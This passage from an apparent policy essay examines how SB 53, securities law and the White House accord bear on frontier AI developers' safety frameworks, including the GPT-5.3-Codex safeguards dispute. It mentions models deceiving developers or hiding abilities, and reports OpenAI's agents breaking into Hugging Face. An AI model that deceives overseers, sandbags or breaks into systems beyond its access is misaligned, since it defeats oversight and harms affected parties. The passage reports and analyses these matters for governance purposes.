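- approval of each Risk Report by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO);
- the vote by the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) when a decision relies heavily on competitors' risks;
- access to the unredacted report for at least 200 employees;
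- external review and the annual compliance review.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, considers the legal document the weaker of the two. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his criticism that the compliance framework has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Calvin's point matters because a developer may use its most capable model internally for weeks before anyone else has it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it manages the risks of internal use, but not to promise to hold a model back, so the document could be lawful even if Calvin is right.

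However, the compliance framework covers a wider range of risks than the RSP. It includes hacking, for which version 3.4 of the RSP has no threshold. SB 53 also counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, which is far below the "existential threats" that the RSP is mainly about.

The law also affects the RSP indirectly, because it bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. If a developer states in a Risk Report that automated monitors cover every internal system, while the executives who approved the report know that one research cluster is exempt, California could seek a penalty for the statement. It could not penalize the exemption itself unless the compliance framework also ruled it out. The ban does not apply to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

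A bolder attorney general might argue that the RSP is itself a framework under SB 53. The law defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which describes the RSP quite well. Anthropic would reply that it has designated a different document as its framework. No court is known to have considered the question.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first prominent claim that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it was treating a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time and "activating the associated safeguards". The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, so the company could not rule out that it belonged at that level.

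The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not activated all the safeguards its Preparedness Framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. On the group's reading, a High rating in cybersecurity also requires protection against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI said it had clarified in the system card that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

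The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not show this, because an earlier, less advanced model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Calvin did not find the documents ambiguous.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company handled uncertainty in two different ways in the same launch. It assumed the worst about hacking because it could not rule out dangerous ability, but it accepted its experts' view that the model fell short on autonomy, which it also could not measure properly. OpenAI also clarified what its rule meant on the day it had to apply the rule, and the clarification allowed the launch. It would have been much more convincing before anyone had tested the model.

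SB 53's good-faith exemption covers statements, not compliance, so a sincere misreading would not automatically excuse a breach. California's attorney general would have to decide whether to sue. The attorney general's office told Fortune it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty or ruling is known to have followed. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misbehaving models, this time for large-scale internal use.

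The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the February case as one of several in which companies set aside commitments that conflicted with a launch. The Midas Project is an advocacy group that looks for such cases, so its list can't show how often companies kept their commitments. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that SB 53 requires little of a company, which may adopt any plan it likes, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

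### Employees who report a breach

The attorney general needs employees to report what happens inside a company. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from catastrophic risk. Breaking the framework that SB 53 requires is a violation, but breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP is not. SB 53 would protect an employee who reported a broken RSP promise only if she also had reasonable cause to believe the public was in such danger.

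Where the protection applies, an employee can sue for retaliation herself, though she must leave enforcement of the framework to the attorney general. Once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can temporarily reinstate her while the case continues and award her legal fees if she wins.

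Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these employees and send the reporter a monthly update on the investigation. Every quarter they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. That exception partly fills a gap in Anthropic's policy, which has no special rule for complaints about the chief executive. The quarterly duty would still apply if Anthropic deleted the quarterly updates from its RSP, but only to reports that SB 53 covers.

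The engineer who finds the exempt cluster may not qualify as a covered employee if her job is to run computers rather than manage safety risk. She could still rely on California's general whistleblower law if she reported a violation of SB 53. Contractors have less protection because legislators removed them from the bill. Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of covered employees' reports, without naming companies. The summary would be the industry's first regular public figure on such reports.

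### What a company tells investors

Selling shares also creates legal risk. Anthropic filed its prospectus under the Securities Act of 1933, which lets people who buy the shares sue if the document contained a materially false statement or was misleading because it left something out. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone. Directors and underwriters are liable too, unless they investigated with reasonable care. The prospectus carries the standard warning that no regulator has judged its accuracy, so any check comes later, through lawsuits.

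A statement such as "we believe our safeguards keep the risk low" is harder to challenge in court because it is an opinion. But the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it formed that opinion. Investors might have a case if a prospectus presented the company's conclusion as settled when its own safety staff had objected in writing, so lawyers drafting a share offering have a reason to ask what the safety staff wrote.

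These rules protect investors, and only indirectly the public. Investors have nothing to sue over if a reckless launch makes money and doesn't hurt their shares. In The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?*, law professor Angela Huyue Zhang proposes extending the approach of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act from financial controls to critical safety controls, with regular outside audits and scrutiny of material weaknesses. She is right that safety failures are often organisational. Anthropic's incidents during outside security tests, for example, came partly from miscommunication with a contractor. The record of Sarbanes-Oxley is a warning, though, because Rice and colleagues found no evidence that companies faced worse consequences for not disclosing their weaknesses.

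### The White House accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page with four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevents them from hacking systems they should not enter.
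2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent board committee receives reports from the internal team and the outsider, and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Trump called it self-policing. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. A signatory could hire a friendly auditor, ask narrow questions and still comply with the accord.

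Anthropic and OpenAI already had most of these arrangements in some form. The fourth layer still improves on the RSP, which does not require anyone to send the annual reviewer's findings to the Board. No law requires Anthropic to follow the accord, but if it does, the directors on its safety and risk committee will hear directly from an outsider and will be responsible for fixing any problems.

Crowell & Moring contrast the accord with a June executive order that set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic welcomed the order as "an important step" and that OpenAI and Google were also positive. In October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, with a report on risks and opportunities due in 120 days, around early February 2027. Zhang writes that the Trump administration has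 rejected rigorous mandatory safety testing because it fears losing ground to China.

No federal statute comparable to SB 53 is in force. OpenAI supports using the nearly identical state laws as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Anthropic wants a federal law, but a draft bill that leaked in the autumn would have overridden much state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, and Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled it better. In November, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation. Under them, developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside the company. The law would also set a speed limit meant to stop AI from taking over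 its own improvement entirely, and control the pace of the most advanced development.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A weak federal law that preempts it could therefore leave developers with fewer enforceable duties than they have now. Congress could also require a pause, which none of the three states does.

### How far law strengthens the five tests

The state laws help most with exposure, by requiring incident reports, protecting informants, penalizing developers that mislead the public and, in Illinois, requiring an audit. They also improve the record, since a California developer must keep unredacted versions of its published documents for five years, and an investigator could demand them. But the summaries that companies send the state about internal use are exempt from public records requests, so they will mostly help officials.

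SB 53 only slightly improves protection against amendment. It requires a company to justify a material change, which the RSP does not, but the company can give its explanation up to 30 days later. For triggers, the law adds a penalty for breaking whatever the company has promised. The attorney general can enforce a framework that calls for a pause when a test fails, but has almost nothing to enforce if the framework says the company "may consider" a pause.

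None of the three laws lets anyone inside or outside a company veto a launch. New York's comes closest, because a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must identify the company, its owners and its contacts, but the act does not make the statement conditional on the model being safe.

A lawyer advising a developer under these rules would naturally recommend promising less. After the SolarWinds hack, the SEC sued the company for misleading investors about its security. In 2024 a federal judge allowed claims over a detailed security statement on the company's website, including its descriptions of access controls and passwords, but dismissed claims over more general boasts in press releases and blog posts. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in 2025, but the ruling still gives companies a reason to avoid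 specific statements in their safety frameworks.

The evidence from AI weakly supports the same conclusion. If Calvin is right, Anthropic put its looser promises in the document that California can enforce. OpenAI's best defence in February was that its framework was unclear. However, developers were making their frameworks vaguer before any of these laws existed. Anthropic gave up its preset tests in October 2024, when nobody could fine it for missing one. It also loosened the RSP in February 2026, even though SB 53 did not require it to comply with that document.

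Keeping two documents may even have protected the more ambitious one, the RSP. If California could fine Anthropic for every missed step in the RSP, the company would have had a strong reason to remove the steps that other developers do not take, such as the Trust's vote. The drawback is that Anthropic's most distinctive procedures depend on goodwill and reputation, as they did in 2023.

Legislators can discourage vague frameworks by setting minimum content. New York's requirement of detail is a start, and its new office may ask for additional reporting where that would help safety. The office could, for example, require each developer to list the findings that would delay a release and name the person who would decide. A developer could still write that no finding would delay a release, but it would have to do so in a document that the law requires it to publish and follow.
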